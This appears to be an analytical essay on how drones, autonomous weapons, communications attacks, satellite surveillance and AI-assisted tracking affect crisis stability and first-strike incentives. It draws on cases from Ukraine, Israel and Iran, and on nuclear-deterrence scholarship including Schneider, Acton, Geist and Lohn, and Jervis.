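Uncrewed forces do most to make waiting easier when they can stay on station for a long time, return home without attacking, and watch a rival without threatening its air defences. It also helps if their owner openly acknowledges their missions, because a rival can then tell a reply from a new attack. Short-lived or one-way drones make waiting harder, particularly when their owner uses them to wear down the other side's defences. The evidence is strongest for restraint after the loss of a single uncrewed system and for greater willingness to deploy such systems. The claims about endurance and weak tripwires rest mainly on reasoning.

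How long a government can wait also depends heavily on how many machines it can spare. A government with a thousand patrol drones can treat the loss of one a week as a nuisance. At that rate, a government with ten would lose its whole fleet in ten weeks, and would have to decide well before then whether to withdraw, send people instead or shoot back.

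## What happens when communications are the first target?

A government with a thousand patrol drones can lose a few every week and keep patrolling, but all thousand may depend on the same satellite link. When a remotely controlled drone flies beyond the horizon, the signals between it and its operator pass through a relay aircraft or a satellite and a ground antenna. The drone's video often goes to a command centre that decides what the operator should attack. Many drones also need satellite navigation signals to know where they are. An enemy that jams the signals, hacks the network or bombs the command centre can disable far more drones than it could shoot down.

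### The Starlink cut-off

The war in Ukraine provided a large example in early 2026. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia stepped up its air attacks on Ukrainian supply lines in January, mostly after Russian developers began fitting large numbers of drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. The terminals let operators control drones at longer range and strike further behind the front.

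Ukraine took evidence of this to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, and the company responded in two steps (DroneXL, 2026). It first cut off any terminal moving faster than 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, which stopped Russian fixed-wing strike drones but largely spared slower Ukrainian craft. On 5 February it introduced a list of approved users and disconnected every unregistered terminal in Ukraine and the occupied territories at once.

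SpaceX's Starlink block disrupted Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, according to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX's Starlink block is already disrupting Russia's elite drone unit as predicted*. A Ukrainian drone commander expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative. Based on later figures from Ukrainian intelligence, Russia could rebuild its entire reserve of Geran attack drones in about one month. A communications network can therefore take longer to replace than the drones that use it.

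Ukraine is also exposed. It was using about 30,000 Starlink terminals, mostly for communication but some on uncrewed vehicles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026). Units had bought many of them outside official channels, so some soldiers expected registration to be messy.

The episode is good evidence of how much a force can lose when its communications are cut, but weaker evidence of how easily an enemy can cut them. SpaceX runs the network and could disconnect Russian users with software. Russia doesn't control the network, so it would have to jam Ukraine's terminals, hack the network or attack a constellation of thousands of satellites.

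### The capability/vulnerability paradox

The more a force gains from a network, the more an enemy gains by attacking that network first. Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox and illustrates it with the SA-3, a Soviet-designed air defence missile. The advertised chance of destroying a target is 50 percent with the old analogue radar and 72 to 99 percent with a digital upgrade. The digital radar can also receive targets from headquarters, but its network connection gives hackers a way in, and crews who rely on automated displays may lose the skill to notice tampering. In 2007 Israeli aircraft flew into Syria without any reaction from its air defences, and later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut them down.

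A short calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the upgraded system has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, and the enemy has a probability q of disabling it before it fires:

Chance of success after the upgrade = 0.9 × (1 − q)

This falls below the old system's 50 percent only if q is above 0.44. If q is 0.2, the upgrade still succeeds 72 percent of the time and is well worth having. But the enemy now has a reason to open a war with a cyberattack, which would have achieved little against the analogue radar.

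Schneider argues that this gives both sides a reason to move first. The weaker side cannot win while the stronger side's network is working, so it wants to disable the network at the start. The stronger side knows this and may attack first to destroy the weapons that threaten its network. In the model, a vulnerable network lowers the weaker side's F and raises the stronger side's S, so both strike thresholds fall.

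Schneider cites Japan's navy as a historical parallel. The navy depended on imported oil, and an American embargo that threatened to immobilize it weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941. The parallel is imperfect because the embargo had already begun and Japan was running out of time, whereas a government that fears for its network may be reacting to an attack that will never come.

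Schneider considers a force most stable when it uses networks but can fight without them, even though such a force is less capable than one built entirely around them. In 2016 Schneider thought no military could be both highly networked and hard to disrupt, because attackers had the advantage in cyberspace. The paradox depends heavily on that advantage, so better defences would weaken it. In a later article, Schneider claims more narrowly that dependence creates "potential pockets of dangerous instability" when adversaries can exploit it, and that greater centralisation could add to the danger. Burdette and colleagues similarly recommend that the US military use AI in ways that support cyber resilience and mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it.

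### Plans to attack command systems early

After watching the United States defeat Iraq in 1991, Chinese military theorists developed systems confrontation, which aims to paralyse an enemy's forces by disabling the systems that connect and direct them. According to *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (Freese, 2025), Chinese forces would attack command and control first, then advanced weapons, then supply, and finally try to break the enemy's morale. They prefer targets that are both vital and weak, and may rely mainly on hacking and jamming, with missiles in support. *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (Wuthnow, 2026) lists data links and network sites among the targets.

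American plans are similar. The Atlantic Council (2026) argues that US forces need working means of disrupting an enemy's sensors, communications and command posts before a conflict begins. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators he wanted to improve the "ability to blind" China, according to Defense Daily's *Counter-C5ISR and Long Range Fires Top of Paparo's List to Deter China*. The Washington Times (2026) reports that his command is seeking more than $18 billion for near-term "space control".

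The U.S. Space Force's *Space Warfighting* (2025) describes three ways to deny an enemy the use of space: attacking satellites in orbit, jamming or hacking their links, and striking antennas, control centres and launch sites on the ground. It quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who held that anything of great strategic importance to one side is therefore worth attacking. Schneider's paradox applies the same logic to networks.

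These documents explain how to fight a war and do not commit either government to starting one. *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture* (Paparo, 2026) comes closest to discussing the choice in a crisis. In it, Paparo wrote that US forces would act faster than any adversary to gain "first mover advantage while mitigating the risk of miscalculation". That could mean moving ships or reinforcing an ally rather than opening fire. But a Chinese officer who reads it next to a request for weapons that can blind China has reason to expect an early attack on Chinese networks, and an American officer who reads about systems confrontation has reason to expect the same of China. Each government therefore has grounds to raise its S.

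China may be more vulnerable to an attack on its communications than its doctrine implies. Wuthnow describes a military culture of micromanagement and decision by consensus. Units used to waiting for instructions will probably cope badly if they lose contact with their commanders.

### After the link is lost

Lost link is the state of an uncrewed system that has lost contact with its controllers. Designers have to decide in advance what the system will do then.

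| Programmed response | What an enemy gains by cutting the link | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone leaves the area | The enemy may follow it home |
| Land | The drone is out of action | The enemy may capture it |
| Loiter until the link returns | The drone is useless while the jamming lasts | It may run out of fuel |
| Continue to a fixed target | Very little | The target may have moved, or leaders may have cancelled the attack |
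| Choose targets itself | Very little | It may attack the wrong target, and nobody can stop it |

When a drone loses contact with its operator in a standoff, the safest responses are to return, land or loiter, because the cause may be a broken antenna or a solar storm rather than jamming. A drone that attacked whenever it lost contact could start a war over a technical fault. But these safer responses also reward jamming, since an enemy could use it to clear drones from the airspace over a disputed island without firing a shot. They also require the drone to determine its position, which is difficult if the enemy jams satellite navigation too.

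An enemy has less reason to cut a drone's communications link if the drone can still reach a fixed target without it. Geran drones can fly to programmed coordinates without an operator, which helps explain why Russia could keep up large raids after it lost Starlink. But coordinates are useful mainly against stationary targets, such as power stations and fuel depots. To hit a moving ship or a mobile missile launcher after losing its link, a drone has to find the target itself.

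A military might set its drones to return home during a crisis and switch them to independent attack if war begins. The order to switch has to reach the drones before the enemy cuts the links, so commanders who expect a sudden attack on communications will want to send it early. This is a form of use-it-or-lose-it pressure in which commanders fear losing control of the drones rather than the drones themselves.

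### Two forces of 1,000 drones

This example compares two forces of 1,000 drones each: a linked force, in which 900 drones need a working link to fight, and an independent force, in which only 200 do. Suppose F is 60 and S is 100 for both the owner and its rival before anyone considers attacking communications, so each has a threshold of 0.6. The thresholds in the table are based on invented changes to F and S, which are roughly proportional to the number of drones that depend on links.

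| | Linked force | Independent force |
|---|---|---|
| Drones still able to fight if the rival cuts every link | 100 | 800 |
| Drones still able to fight if it cuts 80 percent of links | 280 | 840 |
| Rival's threshold | 0.30 (F falls to 30) | 0.54 (F falls to 54) |
| Owner's threshold | 0.40 (S rises to 150) | 0.55 (S rises to 110) |

Autonomy greatly reduces what an attacker gains by cutting communications. Under Lanchester's square law, the 100 drones left in the linked force would have only 1 percent of the original force's strength, while the 800 left in the independent force would have 64 percent. Autonomy protects only against attacks on communications, since a missile that hits a depot destroys both kinds of drone.

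Cutting links also differs from destroying drones because the effect can be temporary. If the owner restores contact after six hours, it regains the use of every drone that returned or landed safely. The rival therefore needs to follow up quickly. Spare relays or a second network would protect even the linked force.

The comparison so far assumes that an autonomous drone fights as well as one with a human operator. Suppose it is half as effective, because its software misses camouflaged targets or wastes shots on decoys. With every link working, the linked force is then worth 950 operated drones (900 plus half of 100) and the independent force only 600. With every link cut, the linked force is worth 50 and the independent force 400. The owner would expect to do better with the independent force only if it thought the rival had more than an even chance of cutting the links. As the software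 improves, an independent force gives up less strength when the links work, and more governments will probably choose one.

### Jamming and onboard guidance in Ukraine

A jammer near the target drowns out the operator's signal with noise, and the noise gets stronger as the drone approaches. If a drone is ten kilometres from its operator and one kilometre from a jammer of the same power, the noise it receives is about 100 times as strong as the signal, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last moments of an attack, when the operator needs it most.

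Both armies in Ukraine have responded to radio jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, and with onboard guidance. In its simplest form, an operator selects a vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone into it even if the picture disappears. The drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target. But software that can follow a vehicle already does part of the work of finding one, and each improvement in jamming gives armies a reason to automate more. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia-Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

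That outcome is plausible but not inevitable. Armies under pressure also look for better links, and have used fibre-optic cables and Starlink terminals to try to keep operators in contact with their drones. But cables limit a drone's range, and the Starlink cut-off showed the risk of relying on someone else's satellites. The pressure towards autonomy is therefore likely to be strongest for long-range drones that have to find moving targets.

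### Submersibles beyond recall

A weapon that can fight without orders may also be unable to receive an order to stop. In one of Leys's scenarios, the United States and China begin fighting in the South China Sea. The United States sends a few stealthy autonomous submersibles, ordered to sink any Chinese naval vessel they meet. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite communications and command infrastructure in the Pacific.

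Two weeks later the UN brokers a ceasefire. While the two governments are negotiating an armistice, one of the submersibles, which cannot receive word of the ceasefire, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they cannot recall the submersibles until they rebuild their satellite network, which China's attacks helped to destroy, and China breaks off the talks.

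Leys draws on Schelling's point that coercion requires believable assurances as well as believable threats. The threat "Stop, or we will attack" works only if the other side expects to be safe once it stops. Suppose a rival will strike if it puts the chance of being attacked above 0.6, and it currently puts that chance at 0.7. A promise to hold fire might lower its estimate to 0.2, in which case it would wait. If it doubts that the government making the promise can control its own weapons, its estimate might fall only to 0.65, and striking would still look like the better option.

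Such weapons might deter an attack. Leys cites a proposal for a swarm that nobody can recall, which would work somewhat like nuclear retaliation. An attacker could not escape the swarm by destroying its owner's command centres, so the attacker's F would rise. The proposal compares the swarm to the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting for years after the Second World War. But a submersible that can sink a cruiser could threaten the peace, which those soldiers were too few and too weak to do.

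A peace can survive a violation. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. The treaty still took effect the following month. Both governments accepted that slow communications were to blame for the battle, but China might be less willing to accept that American software was to blame for a violation.

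Owners can reduce the danger by limiting how long a weapon stays active. If the submersibles in Leys's scenario had disarmed themselves after ten days, none would have been searching for targets when the ceasefire began. But an enemy who learned of the limit could keep its ships in port for ten days. A backup channel that carries only an authenticated order to stop would need far less capacity than a video link, although it would give hackers another target.

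### Satellites that also serve nuclear forces

An attack meant only to disable drones and other conventional forces could also damage the systems that control nuclear weapons. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) examines satellites, radars and communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The Carnegie Endowment uses "entanglement" more broadly, to include missiles that can carry either kind of warhead and bases that house both kinds of force.

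American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles heading for the United States, but they can also detect conventional missiles aimed at targets in Europe. As Acton explained in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Russia might attack the satellites to help its conventional missiles get past European defences. Washington might then conclude that Russia was preparing for nuclear war.

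Acton identifies two other routes to escalation. First, a government might fear losing its nuclear weapons unless it used them. China, for instance, appears to be considering a policy of launching its missiles while an attack is under way. If it adopted that policy, damage to its early-warning sensors could create strong pressure to fire. Second, the United States might worry that it was about to lose its chance to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before launch and so limit the damage of a nuclear war. Acton thinks that such an attack would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, but that leaders might be reluctant to give up the option.

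Acton (2019) argues in *For Better or for Worse* that the risk is growing because conventional weapons are increasingly able to reach command systems, while US nuclear forces rely more on shared equipment and have fewer backups because of cost-cutting since the Cold War. Freese's list of likely targets for Chinese forces shows how close together nuclear and conventional systems are, since it includes nuclear command and communications and early-warning radars as well as tactical radios and uncrewed systems.

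A leader who overlooks entanglement will set F too low, treating a satellite as a conventional target when destroying it could bring nuclear retaliation. Acton's simplest remedy is to make sure that officials on both sides know what shared systems do before they plan attacks on them. He is more doubtful about threats. In 2018 the United States raised the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command systems, a threat he considers disproportionate and easy to dismiss as bluster. He also suggests an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons at the high altitudes where the most important shared satellites orbit, though he expects political relations to make this very difficult.

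An enemy has one less reason to attack these satellites if drones can operate without them. The drones could be fully autonomous, or they could communicate through a separate commercial network. A force that uses a commercial network, however, depends on a company that can disconnect it.

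## Does constant surveillance reduce the fear of surprise attack or feed it?

Satellites that watch a rival's bases can show a government that the rival is not preparing to attack. The government then has less to fear, which lowers p. But the same images may show where the rival keeps its missiles. If the government could destroy them in a surprise attack, it would lose less in a war that it started, which lowers F.

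Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect constant surveillance to both reduce and feed the fear of surprise attack. Better observation makes it easier to count a rival's weapons, check whether they are on alert and monitor arms control agreements, so governments have less reason to assume the worst. But satellites may also show launchers and bombers getting ready to leave their bases, which can tempt an enemy to strike early. Drones leaving a depot can create the same temptation.

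Suppose that S is 100 and that good surveillance cuts F from 90 to 70, because the government could destroy many of its rival's launchers in their garages. In quiet times the garages stay shut and p is 0.02, so the expected loss is 2 from waiting and 70 from striking. In a crisis the launchers start to move. They may be dispersing for safety or preparing to fire, and the government raises p to 0.75. The expected loss from waiting is now 75. The loss from striking is still 70 but will rise to 90 once the launchers have left, so the government has a reason to strike at once. If it could never find the launchers, F would be 90 throughout, and the expected loss from waiting would still be lower. Surveillance is therefore most dangerous in a crisis, even though it is most reassuring when an attack seems unlikely.

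More information does little to calm a government that is already frightened. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American nuclear first strike. KGB officers abroad looked for signs of war to report, including how many windows were lit at night in government buildings.

### Finding a missile launcher

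Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons to preserve their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an enemy attacks first. A silo cannot move, so Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. To destroy a truck-mounted missile, an attacker has to detect it, recognise it, follow it, pass its position to a weapon and hit it before it moves away.

Optical satellites are useful only in daylight and under fairly clear skies, conditions that occur together about 30 percent of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours.

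Radar works at night and through cloud. One kind builds up a detailed image as the satellite moves, and another picks out moving vehicles from a slight shift in the frequency of their echoes. Cost used to be the main obstacle. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could produce detailed images of a given place only 20 to 40 percent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each small satellite covers ground at about a hundredth of the rate of a large one, so matching the 21 would take roughly 2,100 and cost $10 billion to $21 billion, excluding launch. SpaceX already operates a larger constellation than that, with more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites in orbit in April 2024.

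Other satellites locate radio transmitters, and drones can follow a launcher for hours if air defences don't stop them. These sensors collect far more data than human analysts can study, so the search depends on AI to pick out the few images that matter.

Even very accurate software can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a program that mistook only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for missile launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies a million other vehicles for each launcher. A second sensor that wrongly confirmed only 1 percent of the false targets would leave about one for each real launcher. But combining sensors works only if they make different mistakes, and a good decoy may fool both.

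Software can also be much less accurate than it appears. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. The test took place in or before 2021, and image recognition has improved greatly since. Better software may still fail in a war, because a country may keep its best decoys and jammers out of sight until then.

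### From detection to destruction

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz points out that an attacker needs more than a launcher's location at one moment to destroy it. The attacker has to track launchers across a large country simultaneously and send their positions to its weapons, and the launchers keep moving while the weapons are on their way. If each of the five steps from detection to destruction works 90 percent of the time, the whole sequence works 59 percent of the time, so about 41 of 100 launchers survive. If each step works 99 percent of the time, about five survive.

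A launcher that moves at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within ten kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes. If a warhead destroys launchers within five kilometres, an attacker needs seven warheads to cover that whole area. If the warhead's flight takes only five minutes, one is enough because the launcher can move no more than five kilometres in that time.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) gives more realistic figures from a RAND model. To be confident of destroying one launcher, an attacker would need three large warheads or five smaller ones, fired from submarines ten minutes away. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it. Even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away, which would make the threat far more credible.

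AI makes the greatest difference when an attacker can also bring weapons close, perhaps on drones. Geist and Lohn warn that the opportunity to strike might last only minutes, which would pressure the attacker to take it. If the owner of the launchers saw such weapons gather near its borders, it might feel it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable agreement to keep these weapons a certain distance away.

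Geist and Lohn's report grew out of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, where specialists in AI and nuclear security disagreed about whether AI could make launchers vulnerable by 2040. The camp they call the Complacents thought the problem was too complex and the data too poor for AI to do this. The Alarmists thought that even a system that barely worked would frighten a rival into striking first or building more weapons. The Subversionists expected the owners of the launchers to trick the software. Rapid progress in AI since then has weakened the Complacents' argument about complexity but not the one about data, because no program can analyse a launcher that no sensor has detected.

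Submarines are harder to find than trucks. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and stay within range of Russia. Conventional magnetic sensors can detect a well-shielded submarine only within a few hundred metres. Fetter and Sankaran find that even with a hypothetical quantum sensor that had a range of five kilometres, watching the whole area continuously would take millions of sensors. Sweeping it once a day would take 10,000 aircraft, roughly as many as all the commercial aircraft in flight at any moment, or 100,000 underwater drones, roughly as many as all the ships at sea.

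Seabed sensors could watch narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. British and Chinese submarines have to use known passages like these. But Horowitz thinks that even there, the number of sensors needed would require advances in more than AI.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming strike must destroy the victim's submarines and mobile launchers while also preventing the victim from firing as soon as it detects the attack.

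### China's exposed missiles

China comes closest to the situation that the Alarmists fear. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* estimates what would survive an American nuclear strike, using a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. None of China's present silos would survive, and few of its mobile missiles would survive a strike in peacetime, when most are in their garrisons. If China had put its forces on high alert, up to 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads might survive a strike in the 2030s. The difference between peacetime and high alert worries Fetter and Sankaran, because an attacker would do much better by striking before the launchers left their garrisons.

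The United States would still have little reason to try. CSIS notes that each surviving warhead could devastate a city, so F remains close to S. The United States would also use up warheads it needs to deter Russia, and conventional missiles could not reach the silos deep inside China.

However, China's position looks worse to its own leaders. A Chinese leader who doubts that enough missiles would survive an attack has a high S and a reason to launch on warning. Geist and Lohn describe a similar change in Russia, where fears about the survival of mobile missiles seem to have revived interest in large silo-based missiles that Moscow would have to fire during an attack. Better tracking can also feed an arms race, because countries will build more nuclear weapons to make up for a rival's improved reconnaissance, as FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues. China's silos fit that argument,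 although CSIS thinks Beijing has several motives for building them.

### Hiding with AI

Technology can also help a country hide its launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. According to Fetter and Sankaran, nobody could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite image. They add that a country could now deploy hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one and use AI to produce convincing radio signals.

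RAND's 2026 report on AI and future warfare develops this into a general case for deception. It proposes "fog of war machines", which ScienceBlog describes as battle-management software for misleading an enemy. The software would direct decoys, move troops when no satellite was overhead, generate fake radio traffic and reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, explain why this should favour the side that is hiding. The hiding side can study its own forces in full and test its deceptions on them, while its enemy has to train software on limited data that may be false.

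RAND also argues that combining data from many sensors is computationally hard. Suppose a satellite takes two pictures of ten identical trucks. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in one picture to those in the other, but a well-known method finds the most plausible match quickly. With a third picture, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the trucks across all three, and no known method is guaranteed to find the best one quickly as the numbers of trucks and pictures grow. Such problems are called NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Faster computers help only a little, because a few more trucks can cancel out the gain.

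Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of a book by Geist, accepts the mathematics but notes that it applies to the worst cases, which real battlefields may rarely produce, and that a computer can often find an approximate answer much faster than an exact one.

Neither limit does much to help a government planning a disarming strike. Its opponent will use decoys to create the hardest cases it can, and if an approximate answer misses three launchers out of 100, the attacker could lose several cities. The same answer would be excellent for a general who only wants to destroy most of an enemy's tanks. The argument from computation therefore applies more strongly to nuclear forces than to armies. It is also less widely supported than the number of publications suggests, because Geist wrote the book and co-wrote the workshop report, the 2019 essay and the RAND study.

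However, deception also harms stability. If launchers look like lorries and much of the radio traffic is fake, a rival can no longer destroy the launchers, but it can't confirm that they are staying at their bases either. F rises, while p stays higher than it would if both sides could see clearly. Geist and Blumenthal expect this to produce "a more jittery world", in which governments distrust even honest efforts at openness. A government could limit the problem by letting inspectors count its launchers while keeping the launchers' daily movements secret.

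Geist and Lohn think that accurate intelligence could make secret attacks harder to prepare and allow countries to keep smaller arsenals. But both sides would need peaceful intentions and similar access to intelligence, because the side with less accurate information would probably feel more exposed.

### Second-strike confidence and risky automation

Tracking can make a nuclear crisis more dangerous even if nobody uses it to attack. Horowitz argues, consistent with his 2019 paper with Scharre and Velez-Green, that countries confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. *Out of the Loop Again* cites the Soviet "Dead Hand" as an example of a system that could help ensure retaliation after a first strike destroys a country's command network.

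The examples fit the claim only roughly. The United States has strong second-strike forces and declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting. But Russia, which has developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone, also has one of the largest and most varied arsenals in the world. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in automation to its weak conventional forces, while Geist and Lohn attribute it to fear of American missile defences and of attacks on Russia's nuclear forces. If Geist and Lohn are right, automation's appeal depends on how vulnerable a government feels, and better American tracking could make Moscow accept more automation even if the tracking never found a launcher.

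AI could also make warning systems safer by recognising a missile launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. Horowitz cautions that engineers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones. Officers who trusted the software too much might also stop questioning it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly judged that a warning of an American attack was false, but a future officer with more faith in the system might believe a similar warning.

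### Three surprises under surveillance

Extensive surveillance has not eliminated surprise from the war in Ukraine. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) describes armies there firing large numbers of precision weapons at targets found by military and commercial sensors. Yet on 6 August 2024 thousands of Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in a surprise attack and quickly broke through a thin defence of border guards and conscripts. Within a week Ukraine's commander claimed control of about 1,000 square kilometres.

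Ukraine could not hide every soldier near the border, but it could hide their purpose. It had been warning of a Russian attack on the neighbouring Sumy region, so reinforcements there looked defensive. Few of the soldiers knew the plan until shortly beforehand, and Ukraine did not tell its main allies. Andrei Gurulyov, a Russian member of parliament and former general, said that commanders had received a report of the preparations about a month earlier, and that the order from above was not to panic. Russia seems to have failed more at interpreting the preparations than at detecting them. The Modern War Institute makes the same point about the battle of Cannae in 216 BC, where the Romans could see almost all of Hannibal's army and still misjudged what it would do.

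On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from the front. According to CSIS, Ukraine's security service spent 18 months planning to hide small drones in cargo trucks and launch them near the bases. Satellite images had long shown the bombers parked in the open, which helped Ukraine choose its targets. Surveillance did not help Russia notice a few trucks in ordinary traffic.

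Estimates of the damage differ widely. CSIS counts 40 aircraft as successfully targeted and cites experts who thought Ukraine might have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's working strategic bombers. American officials estimated at the time that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Even if the higher estimate is right, the attack left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched.

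Israel opened a war by similar means on 13 June 2025. Its agents had smuggled attack drones into Iran, and Israel used the drones with aircraft and long-range weapons against air defences and missile launchers. The timing also helped, because Iran and the United States were due to hold nuclear talks two days later. CSIS reports Israel's claims that it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves contained about 150 missiles, and later waves only tens.

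Israel's attack is the strongest of these cases for the view that surveillance and hidden drones can lower F, because Israel chose to start a war, whereas Ukraine was already in one when it attacked Kursk and the bomber bases. But Israel's motive was largely preventive, to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and it had spent years infiltrating the Iranian military. American pilots struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Israel did much better with good intelligence and control of the air, yet Iran still fired hundreds of missiles. A similar result against a nuclear power would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

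### How much warning do drones give?

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it spent months gathering well over 100,000 troops near the border. Commercial satellites photographed their camps, and the United States publicly warned of an invasion. An attack by a few dozen drones carried in lorries involves no such build-up for satellites to photograph.

This matters because an absence of preparations is reassuring only if a government would probably have noticed them. Let d be the chance that it would notice preparations for an attack. If it sees nothing, and its sensors never give false alarms, its new estimate is:

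Chance of attack after seeing nothing = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

The table starts with p at 0.1 and uses invented values for d.

| Form of attack | Chance of noticing preparations (d) | Chance of attack after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion by a mobilising army | 90% | 1.1% |
| Large drone raid from fixed launchers | 50% | 5.3% |
| Small drones hidden in lorries | 10% | 9.1% |

If surveillance showed no aircraft in the sky and empty roads, a state could almost rule out an invasion, but it would learn very little about whether a hidden drone attack was coming. Small drone forces therefore weaken the main way surveillance calms a crisis, which is by showing that no attack is coming.

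Hidden drones can damage parked aircraft, radars and missile trucks, but they cannot occupy territory, break open a silo or reach a submarine at sea. Thousands of larger drones could do more, but they need depots and launch sites like those that both armies in Ukraine regularly find and attack. The greater danger is a small hidden force that disables air defences just before aircraft and missiles arrive, as in Israel's attack. Aircraft and missiles already within range need no mobilisation, so the victim might get almost no warning of the larger attack either.

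A government that cannot count on warning can still make an attack less worthwhile. CSIS notes that American bombers also lack adequate protection and recommends investing in more resilient bases for them. Hardened shelters would lower the owner's S and raise the attacker's F, even if the attack came without warning.

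## Can a state tell whether a rival's autonomous weapons are meant for attack or defence?

Few military purchases protect a state without endangering others. Hardened aircraft shelters do, but a fleet that can keep trade routes open can also raid a rival's ports, and a drone that patrols a border can usually fly across it. This creates the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe.

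*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates the difficulty of telling offensive from defensive weapons with the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy also left Germany's trade and colonies vulnerable. When Germany expanded its fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, objected that a superior German navy would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

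### Jervis's four cases

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

Attack has the advantage if it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. One test is how much it costs to offset a rival's purchase. If a government buys 100 drones that could attack, and its rival can restore its own safety by buying 50, the first government then needs only 25 more, and the purchases shrink until the two sides have bought about 200 drones in all. If each response has to be 20 percent larger than the purchase that prompted it, the purchases go from 100 to 120 to 144 and keep growing. The other test is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces both sides already have. This is the comparison between F and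 S, so a large advantage for attack means a low strike threshold.

Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones affects p, the estimated chance of attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is planning aggression. If 90 percent of aggressors would buy a certain weapon but only 10 percent of peaceful states would, seeing the rival buy it raises the estimate to 69 percent, and seeing the rival go without it lowers the estimate to about 3 percent. If 80 percent of peaceful states would buy the weapon too, the purchase raises the estimate only to 22 percent, so the government learns almost nothing from it.

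The two questions produce four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can usually both be safe |
| **Weapons look different** | Aggression is possible, but an aggressor's purchases give warning | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy attack weapons |

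In the most dangerous case, attack has the advantage and weapons meant for attack look the same as those meant for defence. A government that wants only to keep what it has buys the same weapons as an aggressor, because defensive ones would not protect it, so its rival cannot tell that it is peaceful. Because striking first is the best protection, either side may attack in a crisis that both would prefer to settle. Changing either condition would help a good deal. If the weapons looked different, a peaceful government could show restraint by not buying the threatening kind. If defence had the advantage, a government that misjudged its rival could still wait and defend itself.

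Jervis finds no perfect example of this case but thinks Europe before 1914 came close, because its leaders wrongly believed that attack had a large advantage. Trenches and machine guns heavily favoured the defender, so Jervis thinks Europe would have been in the doubly stable case if governments had understood this.

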